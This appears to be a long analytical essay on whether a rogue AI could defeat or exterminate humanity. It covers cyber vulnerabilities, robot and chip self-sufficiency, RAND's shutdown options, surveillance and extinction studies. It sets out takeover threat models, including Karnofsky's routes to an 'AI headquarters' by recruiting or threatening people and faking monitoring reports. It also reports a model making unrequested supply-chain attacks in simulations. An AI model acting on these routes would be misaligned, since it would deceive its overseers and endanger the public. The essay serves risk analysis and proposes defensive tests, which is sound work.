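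Iran's hackers were hard to stop too. The Cipher Brief's *Iran's Digital War Machine Targeting U.S. Infrastructure* (2026) describes how a group linked to the Iranian state erased nearly 80,000 devices at Stryker, an American medical company, in March. Israel had bombed the headquarters that coordinated Iran's hacking, but the hackers moved to satellite internet and continued. They also disrupted American oil, gas and water sites, some of which switched to manual operation. An AI spread over many servers would be at least as difficult to bomb, but it would struggle to disrupt a water plant for long if staff could run the plant by hand.

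### Would defenders find the flaws first?

Many security experts think that attackers will always have the advantage, because a defender has to fix every flaw and an attacker needs only one. Vitalik Buterin disagrees. He expects that once AI can search software thoroughly, developers will find all the important flaws before they release a program, leaving none for attackers with the same tools to find. He also points out that engineers are getting better at isolating the parts of a system from each other. An attacker with a 20% chance of breaking through each of three independent layers has a 0.8% chance of getting through all three.

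Buterin accepts that some flaws will remain, because people often can't say exactly what they want a program to do and companies will go on writing sloppy code for things that don't matter much. He argues that neither exception applies to the software that keeps people alive. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the pessimists believe.

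His argument depends on which flaws each side's tools find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side's tools find 90 of them. If both find the same 90, the attacker has nothing to use. If each finds a random 90, the attacker will find about nine of the ten flaws that the defender missed. So equally good tools don't protect the defender unless they find nearly every flaw or tend to find the same ones.

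Some evidence suggests that AI could help defenders. DARPA ran a contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws, which ended in August 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted (77%, up from 37% a year earlier) and fixed 43 of them, at about $152 per fix. However, 27 flaws remained unfixed, and an attacker might need only one.

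Defenders can take more encouragement from curl, a data-transfer program that experts and AI tools had already checked many times. Epoch AI reports that when curl's maintainers tried Mythos Preview, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If Buterin's argument is right, carefully maintained software should produce results like this. The evidence would be stronger if a much more capable model had also found almost nothing.

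### Old software, late tools and untrusted helpers

Most software doesn't get that much attention. When the PHP flaws became public, 73% of installations were running versions that no longer received updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The small team that maintained PHP had one full-time employee. It had known about the underlying problem for two years and hadn't thought it urgent. The rush to install the fix lasted two days, and nearly a week after the fix, 32.5 million services were still running vulnerable versions and only 11.2 million had been updated, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026).

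Finding a flaw first therefore doesn't protect anyone until people install the fix. This is a serious problem for Buterin's argument, because armies are slow to update their equipment too. A government could reasonably fix its few most important systems first, but the attacks on American water plants suggest that important systems aren't always well maintained. The NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep up with AI hackers and a large proportion that don't.

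Buterin also concedes that a superintelligence could find many software flaws while nobody else had comparable tools. AISI found that the best openly available models were four to seven months behind the leading companies' models at hacking. In that time, a hostile AI could secretly collect flaws in the software of many countries and use them all on the same day. Defenders who caught up later would have to recheck every program they already used.

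Companies can shorten this period by giving defenders the best tools first, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. But this requires the company to control its model, because otherwise those organisations could be relying on a hostile model to check their defences.

AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made more unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Defenders who relied on such a model could end up with the army Shulman describes, full of hidden weaknesses.

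People wouldn't necessarily have to trust the AI, though. For small programs, an AI can write a mathematical proof that the code does what it should, and a simple checking program that people understand can verify every step. People can then rely on the proof even if the AI is disloyal, but the AI could still leave a loophole if it also wrote the statement of what the code should do. For example, a proof that a missile obeys every authorised order is little use if the definition of "authorised" is flawed. Such proofs also can't rule out tampered chips, so Buterin wants manufacturers to build hardware that people can verify.

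### Testing the premise

AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network. A better test of the premise about war would add alert defenders, some with AI tools six months older than the attacker's. An army could copy a brigade's networks, with its actual radios, fuel records and missile software, and let the attacker try to keep them out of action for a month. The organisers would measure L and T for each kind of equipment and count how many weapons could still fire after a day, a week and a month. They should repeat the exercise with several countries' equipment, since an attack that works only against one country's software wouldn't disarm the rest.

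Researchers could test Buterin's claim by having two different AIs search the same program separately. Suppose one finds 60 flaws and the other 50, with 40 in common. If the searches are independent, the program has about 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75 flaws. The two AIs have found 70 of them, so about five remain. If they have only ten in common, the estimate is 300, and about 200 remain. AIs with similar training may miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. Researchers should therefore also use a much stronger model, when one becomes available, to see how many new flaws it finds in programs where weaker models could find no more.

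## Whether an AI could arm, supply and protect itself

An AI that had disabled every army's computers would still need something to fight with. It would also need electricity, spare parts, and people or robots to maintain its machines. Sceptics were making this point long before AI could write a coherent paragraph. Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, set out four conditions for a machine takeover like the one in the *Terminator* films:

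- The machines want to survive or to have power.
- They are more intelligent than people but lack human qualities such as empathy.
- They can fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help.
- People have no way left to override them.

P. W. Singer, who wrote a book on military robots, gave a slightly different list in an interview that year. His list, in Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won't Ever Happen*, includes surprise instead of intelligence. He reasoned that people would meet moderately clever robots before superintelligent ones and would push back at each stage, though he accepted that the last stages might go too fast for anyone to notice.

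Singer thought robots were very far from being independent. The Global Hawk drone could take off by itself, fly 3,000 miles, search for a terrorist for a day and land again, but people had to refuel and repair it. He was less sure that people would be able to override robots, because an enemy could also use an off-switch that is easy to reach, which gives armies a reason to make robots hard to stop. He also anticipated the pessimists' main answer, that a superintelligent machine could trick or blackmail people into doing what it couldn't do itself.

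Randall Munroe, a former NASA roboticist who draws the web comic xkcd, was more dismissive. In *Robot Apocalypse*, he assumed that every existing machine turned on people without any improvement in technology, and predicted that "the robots would all break down or get stuck against walls". Factory robots would be bolted to the floor, most cars would be parked, and military drones would soon run out of fuel and missiles.

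### What robots can do now

Robots have become more capable since Munroe wrote. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that they can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Developers train them on recordings of people steering machines by remote control. Large language models also run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs.

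A robot can do well in a demonstration and still be far too unreliable for a factory that has to run itself. A robot that gets each step right 96% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 44% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would do so 98% of the time. A robot that could notice a dropped part and pick it up again would do much better, so the rate of mistakes that only a person can fix matters most.

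In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their control software, which AI is improving quickly. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, updates Munroe's objection and thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too. Robot hands can't match the touch sensors and fine control of human ones. He also sees a big gap between a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days, and a human body that can work for decades.

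Remote-controlled machines provide some evidence for Cotra's view. Binder points out that people have used them to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Crude mechanical hands can therefore do skilled work if a good enough mind controls them. But people maintained those machines, and an AI at war with humanity might not have human mechanics.

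### How many robots there are

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots the world made in 2025. They also asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand soared.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly output by late 2030, clearly achievable | Yearly output by late 2030, more ambitious |
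|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones of all kinds | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The humanoid figures are the least certain, because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, and a small number is easier to double than a large one. The closest thing to a hard limit is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if they go to nothing else. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

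Drones are easier to make. Workshops supplying the war in Ukraine raised output of first-person-view drones to more than two million a year, at first without proper factories. If 75% of them hit their targets, 100 million drones a year would be enough to hit every soldier in the world more than twice. However, most drones made today aren't weapons. The attacker would also have to find the soldiers and get the drones within range.

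People own the factories that make all these machines, so in an open war they would produce more of them at first. The United States increased its fighter plane output 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, and defenders could do something similar with drones. An AI would have to capture the factories, fool their owners or build its own.

Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary engineers and managers would run the expansion, and they left out robots that build more robots. Both choices make their figures too low for a world with a superintelligence. In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo described how such an AI might speed up the expansion. In his scenario, it would buy or convert car factories, since robots and cars use similar parts. Superintelligences in data centres would steer the robots' arms as they welded and screwed parts together.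 Until there were enough robots, unskilled people could do the building while an AI watched through their phones and told them where each part went.

The plan gets around the shortage of clever robots by running the AI in a data centre. But in war, a robot controlled this way stops working when someone jams its radio link or destroys the data centre. A robot army would need enough computing power on board to fight without that link, as Ukraine's AI-guided drones do for the last part of their flight.

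### Making the chips

Chips are harder to make than robots. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the machines needed to print their finest patterns. Cotra says AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity. If people shut down or destroyed a few sites, neither they nor the AI could make leading chips for years, but the AI's existing chips would go on working.

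Chips wear out, though. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, 35% would be left after ten years and 12% after twenty. At that rate, an AI that lost access to chip factories would have years to learn to make its own chips, as long as it could keep the power on. Electricity would be its most urgent problem, because power stations and grids need constant attention.

Machines and textbooks might not be enough to restart chip-making either. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the equipment behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. Thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She also expects later AIs to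 be good at working things out by trial and error. If she is right, people will teach AI to run the chip factories long before any war.

### How long self-sufficiency might take

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a strict test of self-sufficiency in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AIs would pass if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first they might do this by making their software more efficient. Later they would need robots to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips, and build data centres and power stations. They would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran out and protect themselves from disasters such as solar storms. She thought such AIs might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

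Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it a less than 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening. One of his reasons is the slow spread of Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier. They worked well, and the company has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. He expects factories to automate 95–99% of many jobs with specialised robots and to hire people for the rest.

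Winning a war would require less than passing Cotra's test, because an AI could force some people to work and would need to keep going only until it had won. She and Lee discussed a society in which an AI gives orders through earpieces to people wearing cameras. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. He doubts a few thousand workers would be enough, because some would have to be at the mine in Chile while others climbed telephone poles. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the work of tens of millions of people.

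She thinks the number of people an AI would need matters a great deal. An AI that needed a thousand people could bribe or threaten them one at a time, but one that needed ten million would have to control something like a country. Workers under threat can also sabotage what they make, as some prisoners did when building V-2 rockets for Nazi Germany.

### How fast a robot economy could grow

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast an economy could grow once AI could do all the work. He used US government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from one another. Military planners used the same method after the Second World War to study how fast industry could rearm. Binder calculated that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are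 included. Today there is little point in building many more factories than people can staff, a limit that robots would remove.

Starting from today's economy would take longer, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and that robot output would rise from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years. He assumes that AI can already do any mental work a person can, so his figures cover how long the building would take but not when it would start. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a similar sequence in which AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories, and eventually uses microscopic machines.

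The economists Jones and Tonetti expect automation to work much more slowly. In an early draft of a paper, they estimated that the acceleration it causes would raise output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. They attribute this to "weak links", meaning that when every product needs many tasks, the ones machines do badly hold back the rest. They warned that the numbers would probably change, partly because they had used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks become automated.

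Binder replies to this kind of objection that a few unautomated tasks wouldn't slow growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, all the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is a good answer for an economy in which people want to work for the machines, but in a war people could stop everything by refusing to do the remaining task. An AI whose power stations needed people for 5% of the work would have no power if those people stayed at home. People also need electricity, so they couldn't refuse for long, but the AI would have to keep them alive and willing to work.

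### A seed that could regrow industry

Shulman suggested to Patel that an AI might not need to keep the whole economy running. It could hide a small set of factories somewhere remote, with "the tools to build the tools" to make everything else. He compared today's industry to the Library of Congress, whose millions of books would fit into very small digital storage, and imagined flexible machines like advanced 3D printers replacing huge specialised supply chains. These machines could be worse than today's factories as long as they made parts faster than their own wore out. With these factories, an AI could fight a war that destroyed nearly everything else and still rebuild.

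The condition about wear is strict. If the seed's machines last five years on average, it loses about 20% of them a year. A seed that builds new machines equal to only 15% of its stock each year shrinks, while one that builds 30% grows by a net 10% and takes about seven years to double. A seed a millionth the size of today's industry would need 20 doublings to match it, which would take 20 years at Binder's rate of one a year.

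Kokotajlo thinks growth could eventually be far faster. Grass can double in a few weeks using sunlight and a little water, and algae can double in hours, so he argues that the laws of physics allow a robot economy to do the same. But grass and algae don't make computer chips, and nobody knows how to build a system that can make chips and reproduce that quickly. Cotra takes the possibility seriously and thinks superintelligent AIs might develop tiny, partly biological, self-reproducing machines before there were enough ordinary robots. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but suspects it could take decades.

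Shulman says that with current technology the seed would have to be very large, which would make it hard to hide. An AI that could make a small seed would already have far better manufacturing than people, and would have needed laboratories and workshops to develop it. Until then, Shulman says, people could still physically destroy its servers.

### Whether people could cut the AI off

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, studied three ways to stop an AI that had already spread around the world. He chose options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly without help from other countries.

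Munroe suggested that nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere could help people by creating an electromagnetic pulse that would destroy the machines' circuits. Vermeer is much less hopeful. He estimates that a strong pulse over just a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The pulse might do more damage to the electricity grid, which people need at least as much as the AI does. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, the attack could leave people worse off than the AI. Other countries could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back.

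Shutting down the internet would keep the AI from spreading and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. One method is to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most look-ups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Shutting down the networks of the large companies that carry most of the world's traffic would be more effective, but many of those companies are outside the United States.

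Physically cutting the connections would be harder still. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would remain. Any shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services, factories and armies. It wouldn't destroy the AI, and people would have to hunt for the remaining copies without using the internet.

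The last option is to use other software against the AI. Vermeer describes one kind of program that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needed, and another that would find and delete the AI's copies. The second kind would have an advantage, because people could give it whole data centres while the AI had to steal its computing power. But if it had enough freedom to beat a rogue AI, it might itself get out of control, and if people restricted it tightly, it might lose. Vermeer considers this option more promising than the other two, though still highly speculative.

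He concludes that none of the three is likely to work reliably. His study doesn't cover cutting power to particular data centres, which he expects would usually be a better choice when people know where the AI is. He also thinks governments that had agreed on a plan beforehand could do much more than one country acting alone.

### Could it hide?

How easily people could shut the AI down may depend mostly on how much computing power it needs. Karnofsky's 300 million copies, at 10^14 operations a second each, would need 3 × 10^22 operations a second. A leading AI chip of 2022 did about 10^15 and used roughly a kilowatt, including its cooling. The copies would need about 30 million such chips and 30 gigawatts, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips are more efficient, but even if each copy used only as much power as a human brain, about 20 watts, together they would need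 6 gigawatts. Governments could easily find that much equipment. A million copies running on the 2022 chips would need only about 100 megawatts, about what one large data centre uses.

An AI could still hide in places where people expect to see large data centres. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AIs planning a revolt would first set up an "AI headquarters", where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. He suggests several ways to get one:

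- Human allies could rent the servers and buy the land in their own names. The AIs might win them over with money, threats or an honest promise to treat them better after the takeover.
- AIs running in a company's data centre could break into its monitoring systems and make it look as if they were doing their jobs.
- They could threaten political leaders or the heads of AI companies.
- If they already operated military drones, they could defend some territory themselves or make a deal with a government to protect it.

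The authorities would struggle to recognise an AI headquarters owned by a human business. Karnofsky thinks that once it had weapons and allies, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries. The AIs could also spread themselves over several sites, some underground.

An AI could plausibly survive on rented servers, but they are a weaker basis for winning a war, because a rented data centre still depends on a public grid for electricity and on human suppliers for spare parts. Large arms factories would also attract more attention than servers do. Karnofsky's strongest case is therefore the company whose AIs fake their reports, since its owners would keep paying for the electricity, chips and workers.

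People would also have to find out that an AI was responsible. In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that identifying the attacker was essential to deciding how other countries should respond. Governments that blamed a foreign rival could spend the first days of a war threatening each other instead of shutting down the AI's servers.

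### If the AI waits

Most of these obstacles shrink if the AI waits for people to automate industry for their own reasons, which Binder thinks would be strong. If a country's output doubles every year, a two-year lead gives it four times its rival's production, including of weapons. Any country that banned the machines would fall behind one that allowed them.

In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages by what would happen to an industry's output if all its human workers disappeared. The table applies these stages to the production of AI, from the mines to the data centres, and adds what each would mean in a war.

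| Stage | Output if the people disappeared | What it would mean in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Today | It stops | People can halt the AI by refusing to work, at great cost to themselves |
| Adequacy | It falls sharply but doesn't stop | The AI can survive without people, but a war would badly weaken it |
| Parity | It falls by less than if the AIs disappeared | People lose more than the AI does when the two sides stop cooperating |
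| Supremacy | It rises | People have no economic hold over the AI |

Cotra expects every country to depend on a fully automated military by the time AI production reaches supremacy, and thinks AIs could then take over the world easily if they wanted to. People would depend on machines for much more than the robot army that stops obeying in Shulman's scenario. Machines would also be growing their food and running their hospitals, so any of Vermeer's shutdowns would harm people more by then.

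The AI could have to wait a few years or half a century, depending on whether Cotra or Lee is right about robots. A long wait would increase the risks Shulman mentioned, that people discover the plot or replace the AI with a newer model. It would also make Singer's condition about surprise less likely to hold, since people would see weaker AIs misbehave and could respond.

People could also keep some essential jobs for themselves. By Binder's reasoning, reserving one task in 20 for humans would cost an economy little until it had grown about 20-fold. A country could require that only people load ammunition or replace a part that every chip factory needs. The AI could still threaten those workers or secretly design robots to do their jobs, and countries in an arms race would be tempted to drop the rule. But the rule would cost much less than banning robots, and it would keep AI dependent on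 people, as it is now.

### Counting the people an AI needs

Researchers could settle much of this by working out how many people AI depends on. Cotra wants a detailed map of the jobs involved in running AI, from power stations to TSMC's factories, showing which are done by people and which by machines. Repeating the count each year would show how fast the number was falling. If it dropped from tens of millions to thousands by the mid-2030s, supply would no longer be a strong reason to expect an AI to lose. If robots took over most of each job but the number stayed in the millions, Lee would probably be right that the last few per cent of the work is the hard part to automate.

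Cotra and Lee largely agree about what else to watch. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids made, and progress in general-purpose robotics. Lee would look especially at cost and how long robots last between repairs. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the equipment. He considers humanoids the best early warning because a factory that uses only specialised machines will still need people to do the work around them.

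A company could also test self-sufficiency directly by locking everybody out of a data centre and its power station for a month, with robots inside and engineers ready to step in. It would record every fault and whether the robots fixed it. A longer trial at a chip factory would be more informative, since chip-making depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. Running the trials with different suppliers cut off would show which parts the robots could make themselves.

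Governments could test shutdown in a similar way. They could put a harmless program on servers that volunteers had rented from ordinary companies in several countries, then ask investigators to find and switch off every copy. If the search took days, the AI headquarters Karnofsky describes would be vulnerable, but if it took months, the AI would have time to recruit allies and start building. In some tests, investigators should have to work without the internet and with some of their monitoring tools giving false reports.

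## The step from defeating humanity to killing everyone

An AI that had beaten every army would still face billions of people. Some might fight on after their governments surrendered, as insurgents have often done against much stronger armies. Others might survive in places the AI didn't search.

### Would insurgents outlast an AI?

The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021 after 20 years of war, and the Viet Cong, backed by North Vietnam, also outlasted the Americans. Shulman attributes this to legal and ethical restraint on the stronger side, but he also told Patel that AI would be "overwhelmingly strong" at controlling individual people, which the Americans did badly.

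Restraint explains only part of these defeats. The United States dropped more bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia than it had in all of the Second World War. The Soviet Union showed less restraint in Afghanistan, where its war killed perhaps a million civilians, but it still withdrew in 1989. Russia did crush the Chechen separatists after 1999 with brutal methods, but it had help from Chechens who had changed sides.

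Outside support probably matters more than the reason Shulman gives. The Taliban could rest and recruit in Pakistan, the Afghans who fought the Soviet Union had American weapons, and the Viet Cong got Soviet and Chinese weapons through North Vietnam. Rebels against an AI that had beaten every government would have no foreign backer and no safe country to retreat to, so these wars are weaker precedents than they look.

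Occupying the world would still take a lot of soldiers or machines. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgents suggests at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents, which comes to at least 160 million for eight billion people. The more ambitious forecast for humanoid robots is 5–10 million a year by late 2030. An AI could use human police, as occupiers usually have, or take over robots that people had already bought. RAND researchers warn that a software update might one day be enough to put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. The AI could also use a smaller force if it always knew where the rebels were.

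### What surveillance can reach

Shulman told Patel that insurgency is not the way to avoid an AI takeover. He thinks the world already has enough cameras and microphones, mostly in phones, to monitor everyone alive. Governments lack the labour to follow it all, but an AI with hundreds of millions of copies would have enough. He mentions a scenario in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in which people have to carry a device that can kill them by remote control, and satellites and other sensors would find anyone who refused.

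This argument is persuasive for cities but much less so for remote places. More than two billion people didn't use the internet in 2025. The company Planet photographs nearly all of the world's land every day, but each pixel is about three metres wide, so a house fills a few pixels and a person doesn't show up. Sharper satellites photograph much less land each day, and ordinary cameras can't see through a forest canopy or into a cave.

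Osama bin Laden avoided phones and the internet and hid from the United States for almost ten years, until analysts followed a courier to his house in a Pakistani town. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier, held out on a small Philippine island until 1974, 29 years after his country surrendered, despite several search parties. An AI would search better than those parties did because it could study every image and recording it had, but it would still need those images and recordings.

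Both men had to give up a lot to stay hidden. Bin Laden's one link to his organisation gave him away, and Onoda had no effect on anything outside his island. Rebels have to communicate, move around and collect weapons, all of which makes them easier to find. Shulman is therefore probably right that an insurgency would fail, but people who can't defeat an AI may still be able to live out of its reach.

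Phone surveillance also depends on electricity and working networks. If an AI killed most people or cut off their power, most phones would go dead within days, and the AI would have to look for survivors with its own sensors. The system Shulman describes would therefore work much better for ruling people than for exterminating them.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who studied ways to shut down a rogue AI, also led a project on whether an AI could kill every human. He, Lathrop and Moon published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he explains that they tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and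 they didn't count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors, however many people died.

A RAND team examined how an AI might exploit each of three threats that people often call existential. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the findings.

| Threat | RAND's finding | Main obstacle for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few weapons for so many scattered people |
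| Engineered disease | Could not rule out extinction | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | "A true extinction threat", though AI's part in it is unclear | Years of large-scale production that nobody stops |

The nine nuclear powers have over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer says that firing all of them would be a catastrophe, but the smoke would be less than the ash from the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout wouldn't cover all the world's farmland. His RAND colleague Edward Geist agrees about today's arsenals but, according to the news site The Debrief, thinks a country could build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to.

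Vermeer thinks engineered diseases could probably kill almost everyone they reached, so the AI would still have to reach people who had cut themselves off. The report says only that the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk. In the heating scenario, an AI would organise the manufacture of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, until no part of the planet was habitable. The report calls this a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis, so its sceptical reputation comes more from how difficult the three scenarios would be than from proof that none could work.

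The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

The last is self-sufficiency. According to the paper, an attacker might also combine methods, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, natural or not.

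RAND's study set a very high bar by asking about the death of literally everyone. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But killing 99.99% of people would still be extermination in the sense of killing nearly everyone. The study therefore doesn't show that an AI couldn't exterminate humanity in that sense, which would be easier than killing everyone.

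### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on AI risk, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects that conquerors seldom win by killing everybody. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The group argues that once an AI had gained control in the same way, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked.

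If the whole world surrendered after losing the same share of its population as the Netherlands did in 1940, an AI would have to kill about a million people. But the Dutch government escaped to London and kept fighting, and Dutch commanders had no reason to think surrender would mean the death of the whole population. People who expected extermination would have less reason to surrender, so the AI would need to convince them they would live.

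The events after the surrender support the Observatory's argument more than the surrender itself does. Once the German occupiers controlled the country, they used its detailed population records to deport and murder about three quarters of its Jews. They could not have done this so thoroughly while the Dutch army was still fighting. The Observatory says in its replies to comments that many historical genocides show how easy killing becomes once someone has control.

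One commenter defended RAND by arguing that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that humanity's loss of control wouldn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. He is right about the weapons, but control would change the rest of RAND's analysis. An AI in charge would already control the physical systems, and it wouldn't need to hide a chemical programme from inspectors because it would control them too. Of RAND's four requirements, only the AI's objective and its self-sufficiency would remain uncertain.

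The Observatory is less fair when it treats the scenarios as purely sudden attacks. RAND's heating scenario takes years, and its disease scenario includes a later stage in which the AI goes after isolated groups. But RAND left out a scenario in which the AI begins such efforts after defeating humanity.

An AI that failed to kill everyone at first would have centuries to try again. If 800,000 survivors increased by 2% a year, about as fast as the world's population has ever grown, they would need about 465 years to reach eight billion again. A commenter who thinks RAND overestimated how much robots would have to improve suggested that drones could already do much of the work of killing survivors.

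### People in remote places

Many forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued that an AI that had defeated humanity wouldn't come back to kill the survivors, because it would have no reason to. Between June and October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with very good records on earlier questions) took part in the tournament and estimated the chances of various disasters. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, about one in every 1.6 million alive today.

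Several teams thought that reducing the human population below 5,000 would be extremely hard. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes. A single isolated tribe could survive even the worst disease. One team compared such people to raccoons, which humans don't try to exterminate because they pose almost no threat. Another argued that even an AI with a strange goal would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village.

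The superforecasters' median estimate was a 2.13% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. The ratio of these medians roughly suggests that they expected fewer than one in five AI catastrophes to end in extinction. The AI experts estimated a 3% chance of extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that participants still ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, and suggests this may be because AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

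These forecasts are more than four years old and predate ChatGPT, and many of the superforecasters doubted that very capable AI would arrive soon. When the organisers later asked them to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose to 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The rise between the two dates is consistent with the idea that extinction could come long after the AI took power.

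AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that even if the AI ignored remote people, the side effects of its industry would kill them. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and immunity limits the spread of a disease, but a superintelligence's industry could keep growing until it ran out of matter and energy. It might cover the land with power plants and data centres, heat the planet with their waste, or take the planet apart for materials.

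Waste heat from an AI's industry could alone be enough to kill everyone, including people who pose no threat to it, such as villagers in the Amazon. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). Ten doublings would make that about 20,000 terawatts, or 40 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds only about 4 watts per square metre. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, an AI would reach 20,000 terawatts in ten years. If each doubling took five years, it would need 50. These figures assume the power comes from something like nuclear fusion, since sunlight that falls on solar panels would have warmed the Earth anyway.

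So the raccoon comparison holds only if the AI stops growing its industry on Earth, moves it into space, or takes some care to keep people alive. AISafety.info lists further exceptions, such as an AI that people stop partway through its takeover, or one that cares a little about humans, perhaps because of a deal. Its conclusion that everyone would die applies only to an AI that succeeds completely and does not care about humans at all.

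### The ending of AI 2027

In the pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, the victorious AI spends about three months covering grasslands and ice caps with factories and solar panels, until it decides that people are too much in its way. In mid-2030 it kills most of them within hours with diseases it has let spread unnoticed, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

Vitalik Buterin doubts that the AI could win so easily, because he thinks both sides would gain from AI. He expects better air filters and ultraviolet lamps to cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, quick tests followed by isolation to cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences to cut it by another factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune, so with these measures each case would cause fewer than one new case and measles would die out.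 Sensors that read the genetic material of unknown viruses could also reveal an unnoticed disease before it had reached everyone.

These defences would have to be nearly everywhere. Stopping measles would take about 99% coverage of people's contacts. At 90% coverage, with the rest unprotected, each case would still cause about 15 × (0.1 + 0.9/18) = 2.25 new ones. But partial coverage would slow a disease, leaving more time to isolate, and that is bad for an attacker who needs everyone to be infected before anyone notices.

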